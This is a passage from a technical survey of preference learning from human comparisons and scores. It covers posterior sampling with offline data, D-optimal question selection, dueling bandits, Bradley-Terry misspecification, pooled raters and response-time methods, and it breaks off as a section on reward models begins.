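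Li and colleagues prove that the regret of Anchor-TS is of no higher order than that of purely online posterior sampling, and is lower when the shift is small. They tested Anchor-TS with 2,000 offline rewards, 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, averaging over 50 runs. The best action had a true mean of 0.8 and the others 0.5, but in the misleading offline data the best action had a mean of 0.5 and the others 0.6. Anchor-TS had the lowest regret in every test with biased data. When the offline data were unbiased, plentiful and evenly spread, a simple warm start did slightly better, with no regret. These experiments used numerical offline rewards and didn't include warmPref-PS. Applying the method to comparisons would take further work, because comparisons don't determine the level of each action's worth, and Anchor-TS requires a bound on the error in that level.

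### Follow-up work

*Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for using stored comparisons. It introduces one algorithm that uses offline comparisons to speed up learning from online scores, and another that uses offline scores to speed up learning from online comparisons. The paper proves regret bounds for both and reports that both clearly outperform baseline algorithms on synthetic and real data. The real-data results suggest that the idea can work outside simulations, but they are not evidence for the particular perturbations or rater model of warmPref-PS. Published tests of warmPref-PS seem to come only from its own authors.

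The first author's doctoral thesis, Agnihotri (2025), *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, repeats the algorithm, both theorems and the weights of 0 or 1 in a chapter that it lists as submitted to a journal.

The same four researchers extended the approach in Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. This work keeps the rater model with β and λ, but its actions are whole sequences of steps, such as the turns of a conversation, and the online data are comparisons instead of scores. In each round, the algorithm draws twice from the posterior, works out the best policy for each draw, and asks a rater to compare the results. It aims to minimise simple regret, which counts only the loss from the policy it finally recommends, not from those it tries during learning. Exploration is no longer useful after the last comparison,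 so the algorithm bases its recommendation on the MAP estimate. The researchers report lower regret than existing methods in simulated control tasks and better results in image generation.

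## Deciding which comparison or score to collect next

Posterior sampling aims to give good answers and collects data as a by-product. When judgements are hard to obtain, the learner can instead work out in advance which question it would learn the most from. Statisticians call this optimal experimental design.

### The D-optimal rule

A comparison between two options whose features differ by x adds β²p(1 − p) x xᵀ to the information matrix M. The determinant of M is a single number for the total precision of the estimate, since the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂ is proportional to 1/√det(M). A D-optimal learner asks the question that increases this determinant the most. A standard identity shows what that involves:

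det(M + β²p(1 − p) x xᵀ) = det(M) × [1 + β²p(1 − p) × xᵀM⁻¹x]

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two options are nearly tied, and xᵀM⁻¹x is the variance of the estimated difference in worth. The rule therefore favours pairs that the learner expects to be close and knows little about. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

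In the earlier example, raters had made many comparisons about accuracy and few about brevity, with θ̂ = (1, 0.5), M = diag(100, 1) and β = 1. The last column gives the factor by which each question would multiply the determinant.

| Difference in (accuracy, brevity) | Predicted p | Variance of the difference in worth | Determinant multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
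| (0.1, −0.2) | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| (0, 3) | 0.82 | 9 | 2.34 |
| (−1.5, 3) | 0.50 | 9.02 | 3.26 |
| (0, 10) | 0.993 | 100 | 1.66 |

The best question here pairs a large gain in brevity with a loss of accuracy that roughly cancels it. Shen and colleagues also describe simpler rules. Entropy sampling picks the pair with p closest to 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish the fourth row from the second, whose two answers are almost identical. Another rule picks the pair with the largest predicted difference in worth, which is the last row. A third maximises the determinant of Σ x xᵀ, ignoring p, and also picks the last row. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses D-optimality to choose both the rater and the question, notes that designs based only on feature differences are not guaranteed to be optimal.

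Including p creates a different difficulty, because p depends on the weights the learner is estimating. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls such designs locally optimal, since they are best only for particular parameter values. In practice the learner calculates p from its current estimate, which can lead it to choose poor questions early on. In the last row above, the estimated difference is 5 with a standard error of 10, so the user's choice is much less predictable than 0.993 suggests, and it would reveal a lot about whether the user likes brevity at all. A Bayesian method called BALD instead asks the question that is expected to reduce the posterior's entropy the most. If the posterior is normal, that reduction is about 0.51 for the last row and 0.33 for the fourth, so BALD would reverse the D-optimal choice.

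Developers usually send raters a batch of questions at once, and there are too many possible batches to check them all. Shen and colleagues instead score each candidate pair once, against the information in the whole pool, and take the highest-scoring pairs. A pair's score does not depend on what else is in the batch, so if the pool contains ten near-copies of a good question, the learner may ask all ten. A greedy method avoids this by adding one pair at a time and updating M after each. In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), greedy D-optimal selection generally led to better predictions than random selection on four datasets, although on one the advantage disappeared for batches of 100 or more. Selecting pairs by mutual information or a different Fisher information criterion sometimes led to even better predictions, but took 100 to 1,000 times as long.

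### Personalising an image generator

Schacht and colleagues apply experimental design to learning a person's taste in images. The system builds four prompts in parallel over six steps, and at each step the user picks the best of the four resulting images. The information in a choice is the covariance of the options' features under the choice probabilities, so a choice is most informative when the four images are very different and the user likes them about equally.

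There are too many possible prompts to search one by one, so Schacht and colleagues optimise how often each of four prompt-writing policies uses each word or phrase. They prove that this problem is concave, which lets a standard algorithm find the global optimum. With about 5,000 phrases, the algorithm takes ten minutes on one graphics processor.

To design all the questions before seeing any answers, Schacht and colleagues replace every choice probability with 1/K. For two options and a normal prior centred on zero, 1/2 is the correct average probability, but information depends on p(1 − p), whose average is below 1/4. It is only about 0.11 if the difference in worth has a prior standard deviation of 3. The approximation removes the preference for near-ties, so the design favours varied images even when the user's choice would be easy to predict. They describe an adaptive version that re-estimates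 the probabilities between batches, but their main experiments use the fixed design. Those experiments also replace D-optimality with V-optimality, which minimises the variance of selected predictions, here the differences in worth between phrases of the same kind.

They first simulated users with known parameters and found that the designed questions recovered those parameters more accurately than random questions. They then had GPT-4.1-mini play the user for ten styles, with 300 training choices per style. The model fitted to answers from the designed questions predicted 60.4 percent of held-out choices, compared with 51.1 percent for random questions and 25 percent for guessing. The designed questions did better on seven styles, by up to 28 points (cyberpunk), and worse on three, by up to 23 points (forest scenes). Because the gain varied so much across styles, its average of 9.4 points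 has a standard error of about 5.3, and ten styles are too few to rule out chance.

The test also probably favours the design. Schacht and colleagues tested each method on its own held-out questions, and the designed questions contain more varied images, which should make choices easier to predict. The results from simulated users are better evidence, because both methods had to predict choices between prompts built from the same set of unseen phrases. An extension in which GPT-2 models write the prompts does use D-optimality. It produced more varied prompts, but Schacht and colleagues did not test whether those prompts improved the estimates.

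### Dueling bandits

Experimental design treats every question as equally burdensome, but the burden on a user who has to read the answers is greater when the learner picks poor ones. Bandit problems account for this difference. A learner repeatedly picks from K options and observes only the results of its own picks. In a dueling bandit, it picks two options per round and sees only which one won.

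Without scores, regret has to be defined using win probabilities. An option's duel gap is the probability that the best option beats it, minus 1/2, and the regret of a round is the average duel gap of the two options in it. If A is the best option and beats B 73 percent of the time, B's gap is 0.23. The regret is then 0.115 for a duel between A and B, 0.23 for B against itself, and 0 for A against itself. Comparing A with itself gives no information, so the learner has to accept some regret to find out which option is best. The definition needs a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other more than half the time. The softmax model always has one if no two options tie for the highest worth.

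### Paying only for the cheaper feedback

In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a learner that, in each round, picks one option to receive a score of 0 or 1 and, separately, two options to duel. Its total regret is α times the regret from scores plus (1 − α) times the regret from duels.

Their lower bound starts from the evidence that a learner needs before it can stop trying a poor option k. Let μ_k be the option's mean score, with option 1 the best, and let ν_kl be the probability that k beats l. For large T, any learner that tries poor options only rarely in the long run must satisfy

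N_k × kl(μ_k, μ₁) + Σ M_kl × kl(ν_kl, ½) ≥ ln T

where N_k is the number of scores for k, and M_kl is the number of its duels with a better option l. The function kl measures how easily data distinguish one probability from another. Evidence from scores and duels adds up, and each source has a fixed cost in regret per unit of evidence. The cheapest strategy is therefore to get all the evidence about an option from whichever source is cheaper for that option. If the best opponent for a duel is option 1, the regret from option k is at least

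ln T × min{α × score gap / kl(μ_k, μ₁), (1 − α) × duel gap / (2 kl(ν_k1, ½))}

where the score gap is μ₁ − μ_k. (The published bound leaves out the 2, which follows from averaging the two gaps in a duel. This affects only the constants.)

Suppose the best option has a mean score of 0.8 and α = 0.5. The last two columns give the regret from ruling out each poor option, as a multiple of ln T.

| Poor option | Mean score | How often the best option beats it | Cost using scores | Cost using duels |
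|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 60% | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| C | 0.75 | 80% | 3.39 | 0.39 |

The total cost is 1.06 when the learner uses scores for B and duels for C, compared with 4.06 using only scores and 1.63 using only duels.

The learner does not know these costs in advance. Wang and colleagues propose two algorithms:

- ElimFusion keeps one list of candidates and collects scores and duels evenly across it. It drops an option as soon as either the scores or the duels show with enough confidence that another option is better. This is simple, but the learner pays for both kinds of feedback on every option until it drops that option. The part of its regret bound that depends on duels also has an extra factor of K.
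- DecoFusion keeps separate lists for scores and duels. In each round it randomly chooses one kind of feedback for exploring and uses the other on the option it currently believes is best. It explores with duels with probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 0.5 when α = 0.5 and 0.94 when α = 0.8. When the best opponent is the best option, its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

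The squares in that probability correct for a mismatch between the evidence DecoFusion uses to sort options, which grows with the square of the gap, and the regret from a try, which grows only with the gap itself. If one kind of feedback adds no regret (α is 0 or 1), DecoFusion explores only with that kind, and its regret stops growing with T. In simulations with α = 0.5, it had the lowest regret of the four algorithms in every setting, and in one setting its regret was about 1/41 of ElimFusion's. That ratio is mostly due to how inefficient elimination is. DecoFusion also beat a more informative baseline, which runs the best known algorithm for each kind of feedback separately.

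These results require almost no link between scores and duels. Wang and colleagues assume only that, in any pair, the option with the higher mean score wins more than half of the duels. The table above satisfies this assumption, but no shared θ could produce it. C's mean score is closer to the best option's than B's is, but C loses to the best option more often. Under the softmax, an option closer in worth to the best option always loses to it less often.

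A learner that assumes so little can't pool its data. Scores don't help it predict duels, and it learns nothing about D from a duel between B and C. With ten answers, it has to estimate 10 mean scores and 45 win probabilities, while a learner with a shared θ and four features estimates four weights. In the running example, ten comparisons and eight scores reduced the probability that B is better than A to about 5 percent. If raters kept choosing A 80 percent of the time, ElimFusion with a 5 percent error setting would need about 200 duels to discard B using duels alone. Part of this difference is due to ElimFusion's stricter guarantee, which has to hold in every round. A learner with a shared θ needs much less data, but it can become confident in the wrong answer if the link between scores and choices is wrong.

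### Ratings first, comparisons later

Even with a shared θ, D-optimality can be a poor way to choose between a score and a comparison, because the determinant also increases with information about the overall level of the worths, which does not affect which option is best.

In the running example, each answer's worth has variance 1/2 before any data are collected. One score for A with σ = 1 would multiply the determinant by 1.5, and one comparison of A and B would multiply it by 1.25, so the D-optimal rule selects the score. But the comparison would reduce the variance of d more, from 1 to 0.80 rather than 0.83. The score has the larger effect on the determinant because it also reduces uncertainty about the average worth of the two answers.

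Goldberger and Rudi write that they initially made a similar mistake. They study how to select the best k items from a large pool with a limited budget of thumbs-up ratings and comparisons. Only the final selection counts, so there is no penalty for showing an evaluator a poor item. Their method sets a threshold that, on average, k items exceed. The expected error is the total amount by which the currently selected items are expected to fall below the threshold and the others to exceed it. The next question is the one expected to reduce this error most relative to the budget it uses. With a fixed threshold, a rating could reduce the expected error just by revealing the average worth. They therefore let the threshold move with the items' worths, so that raising every worth by the same amount raises the threshold equally and leaves the error unchanged.

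Near the end of the budget, the method switches to a short-sighted rule called the knowledge gradient, which selects the question that would most improve the selection if the learner had to make it immediately afterward. This rule works badly earlier on because a single thumbs-up or comparison can change the estimates by only a limited amount, and when no single answer could change the current top k, every question gets a value of zero.

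In simulations with 40 items and two places, a comparison cost three times as much as a rating. The method spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between items close to the cutoff. This schedule makes sense because an early comparison may only rank two items when neither will get a place.

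Goldberger and Rudi ran 24 configurations with 10 to 160 items. The budget was enough for four ratings per item, and each comparison used two or three times as much of it as a rating. For each alternative method, the table compares the total worth lost through wrong selections with the full method's loss.

| Alternative | Loss compared with the full method |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.34 to 15.9 times as large |
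| Ratings for half the budget, then comparisons | Larger in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29% |
| Knowledge gradient, with the threshold method when it gets stuck | Larger in 23 of 24 cases, by up to 281% |
| RateRank, an earlier method (40 items or fewer) | 1.7 to 12 times as large |

In the second row, a fixed switch at the halfway point does nearly as well in some cases, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the order of the questions. Whether ratings help at all depends on their cost relative to comparisons. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, using only comparisons did about as well as the full method. When a comparison's cost rose to three times that of a rating, the loss increased by 57 to 167 percent with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 percent with both. If reading takes most of an evaluator's time, a comparison takes about twice as long as a rating, and a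 developer might then reasonably skip the ratings.

All these results come from simulated evaluators who follow the model, with ratings correct 75 percent of the time and comparisons 85 percent. Most of the wrong assumptions that Goldberger and Rudi tested did only moderate harm. The most harmful was underestimating the evaluators' accuracy. When the true rates were 85 and 90 percent, the loss rose by 41 percent with 80 items and 74 percent with 160. Good items then collected thumbs-ups faster than the model predicted, so the method's estimates became overconfident and it began comparing those items before it had rated enough of the others. Collecting answers in batches also raised the loss, by 5 to 8 percent with 32 batches and by 31 to 145 percent with only four. The ratings were only thumbs up or down, so numerical scores, which can contain more information, might remain useful for longer.

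### Active collection for language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024) was an early test with language models. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward models from the posterior and asks the rater to compare the best answer under each. It reached high performance with far fewer questions than passive collection, in which the learner doesn't use its uncertainty to choose what to ask. The quality of the uncertainty estimates and the way the learner used them to explore both made a large difference.

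*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats the problem as a dueling bandit whose options depend on the user's question, uses Thompson sampling, and updates the language model as comparisons arrive. It reports better sample efficiency than existing methods. A related method from robotics, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), asks about pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty, which avoids asking about behaviour the learner would never use. It learned faster on average than the alternatives in simulated manipulation tasks with a simulated rater.

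Shen and colleagues tested design rules more systematically, comparing eight of them on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated the last layer of the reward model as a linear model and its inputs as the features. Two classical design rules performed best and were the most stable across settings. Comparing answers to different questions also made labelling more efficient, although most preference datasets compare only answers to the same question. Comparisons across questions give the learner a wider range of feature differences to choose from, but a rater may find it hard to judge a recipe against a legal summary.

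Wu and colleagues proved that when a penalty keeps the model close to a reference policy, the learner can act on its plain estimate, which weakens the theoretical case for elaborate exploration. This is plausible partly because the best penalised policy still gives some probability to every answer the reference model might produce, so the learner keeps seeing varied answers without deliberately exploring. The result concerns how the number of comparisons grows with the accuracy required, so choosing questions well could still reduce that number by a large constant factor.

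Active collection also has a computational cost, because the learner needs a fresh estimate before each new question. Refitting a Bradley-Terry model after every comparison means going through all the earlier data each time. With 10,000 comparisons, that adds up to about 50 million evaluations even if each refit needs only one pass. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, replace refitting with a single update per comparison, which in outline is

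θ ← θ + step size × H⁻¹ (y − p) x

Here y is the rater's choice, coded 1 or 0 as before, and H is a running total of the information p(1 − p) x xᵀ from earlier comparisons. This update resembles Elo's, except that H makes the steps smaller in directions where earlier comparisons have already provided a lot of information. The learner can discard each comparison after using it, so its storage does not grow with the data.

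Li and colleagues prove that the saving need not reduce statistical efficiency. Over T rounds with N features, their regret bound is proportional to N√(κT), where κ is the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)]. They compare it with an earlier bound proportional to Nκ√T. If worths can differ by up to 5, κ is about 150, and the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 12. They also tested the method by training and deploying Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and report that the results support the theory.

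The proofs assume that the features never change, as when a developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer. If the rest of the network keeps training, the features change and H becomes out of date. The learner can't recalculate H because it has discarded the old comparisons.

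## When people do not choose as the softmax model assumes

Maximum likelihood gives an estimate whether or not people follow the softmax model. As the data grow, the estimate converges to the θ that fits the choices best, and the reported standard errors shrink even if that θ is wrong. Some departures from the model only stretch or compress the estimated worths, while others change their order.

### A wrong β

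A learner that assumes β is half its true value infers worths that are twice their true values. This doesn't change the order of the options if the learner has only comparisons, but it can if the learner combines comparisons with scores.

Suppose the user's true weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.7 for brevity. The scored answers differ only in accuracy, so the learner estimates that weight correctly from the scores. The compared answers differ only in brevity, and the raters choose with β = 2, but the learner assumes β = 1. If we ignore the prior, the learner fits a weight of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for brevity, so it wrongly prefers an extra unit of brevity to an extra unit of accuracy.

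If both sources measure the same difference, the error from assuming a wrong β depends on the number of comparisons. In the running example, raters chose A in 8 of 10 comparisons, and the joint estimate of d is 0.74 at β = 1. It would be 0.58 if the learner assumed β = 2 and 0.69 if it assumed β = 0.5. With 1,000 comparisons and the same 80 percent share for A, the estimates would be 1.37 at β = 1, 0.69 at β = 2 and 2.61 at β = 0.5. The tests of warmPref-PS with a wrong β used small sets of comparisons, so they were mild in this respect.

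### A β that depends on the pair

No single rescaling helps if β differs between pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested for such differences with 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. They multiplied the Bradley-Terry log-odds by a factor k, which they fixed at 1 for pairs of unrelated models and estimated separately for pairs of related ones.

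| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3 percent. As with the near-duplicates discussed earlier, shared qualities probably cancel in a direct comparison and leave less noise. If a new version beats the old one 60 percent of the time, the usual formula gives a difference in worth of 0.41. With k = 1.37 the difference is 0.30, which better predicts how much the new version will gain against unrelated competitors.

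The estimate for versions of one model falls to about 1.2 if the analysis includes ties. The 2025 data are consistent with the earlier results but too few to establish each effect separately. Bradley-Terry fit the votes between unrelated models very well. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes with those implied by shared opponents, the slope was 0.99, close to the 1 that Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for related models barely changed the leaderboard's order. The study's worths are averages over many questions, so it does not show that the same problem affects a model that scores individual answers.

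With so many votes, the size of a misfit is more informative than its statistical significance. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a formal test of whether comparisons fit a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. If raters compare every pair of n options m times, the smallest average misfit that a test can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√(nm). With enough data, a test will therefore reject the model over discrepancies that hardly matter.

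### Mistaken labels

Raters sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button. A simple model assumes that a fraction α of choices are coin tosses:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−βd))

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses this formula for choices made by language models, but it can also describe careless people. Every choice probability is at least α/2, so with α = 0.1, even a hopeless answer wins at least 5 percent of the time. The table shows what an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with β = 1 would estimate from unlimited comparisons of a single pair.

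| True d | Share choosing A when α = 0.1 | Fitted d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.944 | 2.82 |

The fitted difference can't exceed 2.94, however large the true difference is. Fitted differences also stop being additive. If A is 2.5 better than B and B is 2.5 better than C, the two fitted differences sum to 4.02, but a direct comparison of A and C gives a fitted difference of 2.82.

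A model with shared weights has to compromise between such results. Suppose a single feature has a true weight of 1, half the pairs differ by one unit of it, and the other half differ by five. With α = 0.1, the fitted weight is only 0.61. The model then predicts that the better answer wins 65 percent of the comparisons that differ by one unit, but it actually wins 71 percent. The pairs that differ by five units cause most of this error, because under the softmax, a win by a much worse answer is strong evidence that the two answers are closer in quality.

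A robust loss reduces the influence of such upsets. Using the formula above as the likelihood gives one such loss. If the current estimate of d is 5 and a rater chooses B, the ordinary loss lowers the estimate with a gradient at 99 percent of the maximum for one comparison. With α = 0.1 in the likelihood, the gradient falls to 11 percent of that maximum. If the error model is right, a learner can estimate α from pairs with a wide range of values of d, but not from a single pair, because many combinations of α and d give the same proportion of choices.

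Mistakes are difficult to separate from ordinary inconsistency in people's repeated judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The softmax model can account for this without any mistakes, since someone who chooses A with probability 0.8 will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement was 74 percent when people had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Strong preferences should rarely reverse, so the 74 percent may indicate some mistakes. But that figure comes from a few dozen comparisons, and some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

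### Cycles

The Bradley-Terry model puts all options on one scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It implies weak stochastic transitivity, which *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines as follows: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that in the same case A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

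A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example. One third of people rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same worth and predicts an even split for every pair. This makes the answers look interchangeable, although everyone has a clear favourite, and more comparisons will not change the result.

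Researchers have reported cycles in psychology experiments and e-sports. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three older chatbots in Chatbot Arena data whose win rates form a cycle, although one model still beat all the others overall. A single example is weak evidence, because three evenly matched models will appear to form a cycle one time in four by chance. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments, reports a 21 percent chance of a cycle when five people rank four designs at random and the majority decides each pair. In the larger Arena dataset, Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than those that don't. Cycles therefore seem unimportant for ranking whole language models, though they could matter for ranking individual answers to a contested question.

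Toyoda warns that failing to find a cycle does not establish that there is none. His test therefore assumes that transitivity fails and looks for evidence against that assumption. With three options, if the observed choices for each pair split 60 to 40 and the majorities fit a single ranking, about 105 comparisons per pair are enough to confirm weak transitivity at the 5 percent level.

The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) use Bradley-Terry, which the paper treats as an approximation to partly cyclic preferences. Its method corrects or gives less weight to labels that both form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This can remove mistakes, but also real disagreement between groups of raters.

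### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose that 40 percent of raters have d = 5 and the other 60 percent have d = −2, with β = 1 for everyone. The mean is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, which favours A. But a learner that pools their choices sees

P(A over B) = 0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.469

and fits d = ln(0.469 / 0.531) = −0.12. With enough comparisons it becomes practically certain that B is better.

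The sign changes because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. People with d = 5 already choose A 99 percent of the time, so the strength of their preference adds little beyond their votes, and the 60 percent majority determines the sign. The error is much smaller when everyone's preferences are weak. If both values of d were a fifth as large, the mean would be 0.16 and the fitted value 0.13. Numerical scores from these people would average out to the right mean however strong their preferences were, if everyone used the scale in the same way.

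The pooled estimate has the wrong sign only because everyone in the example has the same β. If the first group instead had d = 1 and β = 5, it would make the same choices, but the population mean would be −0.8 and B would be better on average.

Pooling also distorts weights when tastes vary evenly around a mean. If everyone puts a weight of 1 on accuracy, comparisons of answers that differ only in accuracy recover that weight. But if the weights on brevity average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, comparisons of answers that differ by one unit of brevity give a pooled weight of only about 0.6. Pooling therefore underestimates the average weight on features that people disagree about.

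### Borda counts and majorities

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result for pooled comparisons. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. This follows because, as described earlier, each option's expected number of wins at the MLE equals its actual number. Expected wins rise with worth, so the option with the most wins gets the highest worth. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that the result determines only the order of the worths. The result also applies when choices vary for reasons other than taste, such as a fact about the situation that affects the choice and that the learner can't see.

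The Borda winner can differ from the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose 50 percent of people rank the answers A > B > C, 10 percent rank them A > C > B, and 40 percent rank them B > C > A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

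A is the Condorcet winner, but the Bradley-Terry model puts B first. This may be a sensible compromise, since 40 percent of people rank A last and only 10 percent rank B last. Xiao and colleagues treat the model's ranking as a failure and ask why training on human comparisons still works well in practice.

They answer that developers usually pay for only one judgment per pair. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, and an option's Borda count is proportional to the number of rivals it beats. Social choice theorists call ranking by that number the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that if one option beats all the others in such data, it gets the highest worth. That worth is infinite without a penalty, for the reasons given earlier, but an L2 penalty makes it finite without changing the order.

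The theorem is about the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the winner in the population. If a different random person judges each pair in the example above, A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B does so with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. One label per pair therefore doesn't favour the majority's choice over the Borda winner. A reward model also shares weights across many questions, so it may in effect average over many people even when each pair has only one label.

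When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair and then fitting the model to the results. In the example, this puts A first. Majority voting also discards the size of each majority, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

### Recording who made each choice

A learner can detect disagreement among raters if the data identify which choices came from the same person. In the example with d = 5 and d = −2, suppose each rater judges A against B twice. About 87 percent of raters would make the same choice both times, compared with only 50 percent if everyone had the pooled value of −0.12.

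A mixture model uses such patterns to sort raters into a few groups, each with its own θ. The developer can then average the groups' worths or serve each group separately. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that mixtures predict language models' choices better than a single ordering, but that result is not direct evidence about people.

Another option is to give each rater a separate β, so that careless raters have less influence. This helps if raters share the same tastes and differ only in consistency. It can't account for raters with opposite preferences, because no positive β turns a preference for A into a preference for B.

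The evidence for adjusting β by type of pair is also modest. In the study by Bakshi and colleagues, a correction with four to six extra parameters predicted held-out votes better than both plain Bradley-Terry and models with hundreds of parameters. Most of that gain came from modelling ties. On later releases of Arena data, the improvement in predicted odds was too small for their test to confirm.

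### Response times

Many datasets are anonymous or contain only a few choices per person, so mixtures and personal βs are hard to fit. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice took. They cite a result that shows how badly choices alone can mislead. In the worst case, even with unlimited choices, the average worth of the best option exceeds that of the learner's pick by a factor of at least

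(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10.

Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift of d per unit of time towards A. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches b and B when it reaches −b. This gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bd))

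which is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b. A stronger preference also reaches a boundary sooner. At β = 1, people with d = 5 take 0.10 units of time on average and people with d = −2 take 0.19.

For one person, choices and times together give d directly. When the person decides, the evidence is at b or −b, and on average it has moved by d times the time taken. With z = 1 for A and z = −1 for B, this means

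d = b × (average of z) / (average time)

This ratio fails for a mixed group. In the example it gives −0.20, which still has the wrong sign. Echenique and colleagues therefore convert each decision into its own estimate of d, z × w(t), where the weight w depends on the time t. They derive the only smooth function w that makes this estimate correct on average for every d. Averages over anonymous people are then correct too, and the example gives 0.8. When worth depends on features, ordinary least squares on these estimates gives the average θ. These are the estimates for someone who chooses A when b = 0.5:

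| Time taken | Estimate of d from this decision |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.03 |

Fast decisions dominate the average, and b also has to be estimated, mainly from the fastest ones. People who click quickly without reading can therefore distort the results, because the method treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted two weights, one for the amount and one for the delay, to each participant's choices, and used the average across participants as the target. They then hid who had made each choice and tried to recover the target from random samples. With 5,000 choices, the method that uses response times reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (1 means the same direction), an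 error of about 3.6 degrees. The Bradley-Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees.

The improvement is consistent, but the ordinary method was already close to the target. The test measured only the ratio between two weights, and the target gives more influence to participants who chose more consistently. The test also used choices about money, which people can understand at a glance.

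Response times for AI answers include more reading time, which is not deliberation. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but they leave delays that vary randomly between decisions to future work. For long answers, they suggest adding a feature for the effect of length. They also assume that everyone has the same boundary b. If some people are more cautious than others, the estimate of b converges to the boundary of the least cautious. The shared boundary, together with equal noise, also puts different people's worths on one scale, so using response times replaces the unknown β with an assumption about how people decide.

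Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to infer a new person's preferences from a few choices and response times, without retraining. For a one-layer version, they prove that predictions from choices alone can stay wrong however many examples the person provides. They report that adding response times solves this problem in theory and improves results on synthetic and real data. They also claim that adapting from choices alone is impossible even for more expressive networks, but their proof does not cover those networks. An ordinary logistic regression on the new person's choices would converge to the right weights if the features varied enough and β were known. The theorem therefore applies to a limit of the one-layer network, which uses one fixed linear rule for everyone's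 choices.

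## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A developer that trains a language model on people's preferences needs a worth for any answer the model might write, and raters can judge only a tiny share of those answers. The usual solution is a reward model, a neural network that learns from recorded comparisons to score new answers. Its standard loss is the Bradley-Terry log-loss with β = 1. For a question q, let a⁺ be the answer a rater chose and a⁻ the one the rater rejected. The developer minimises

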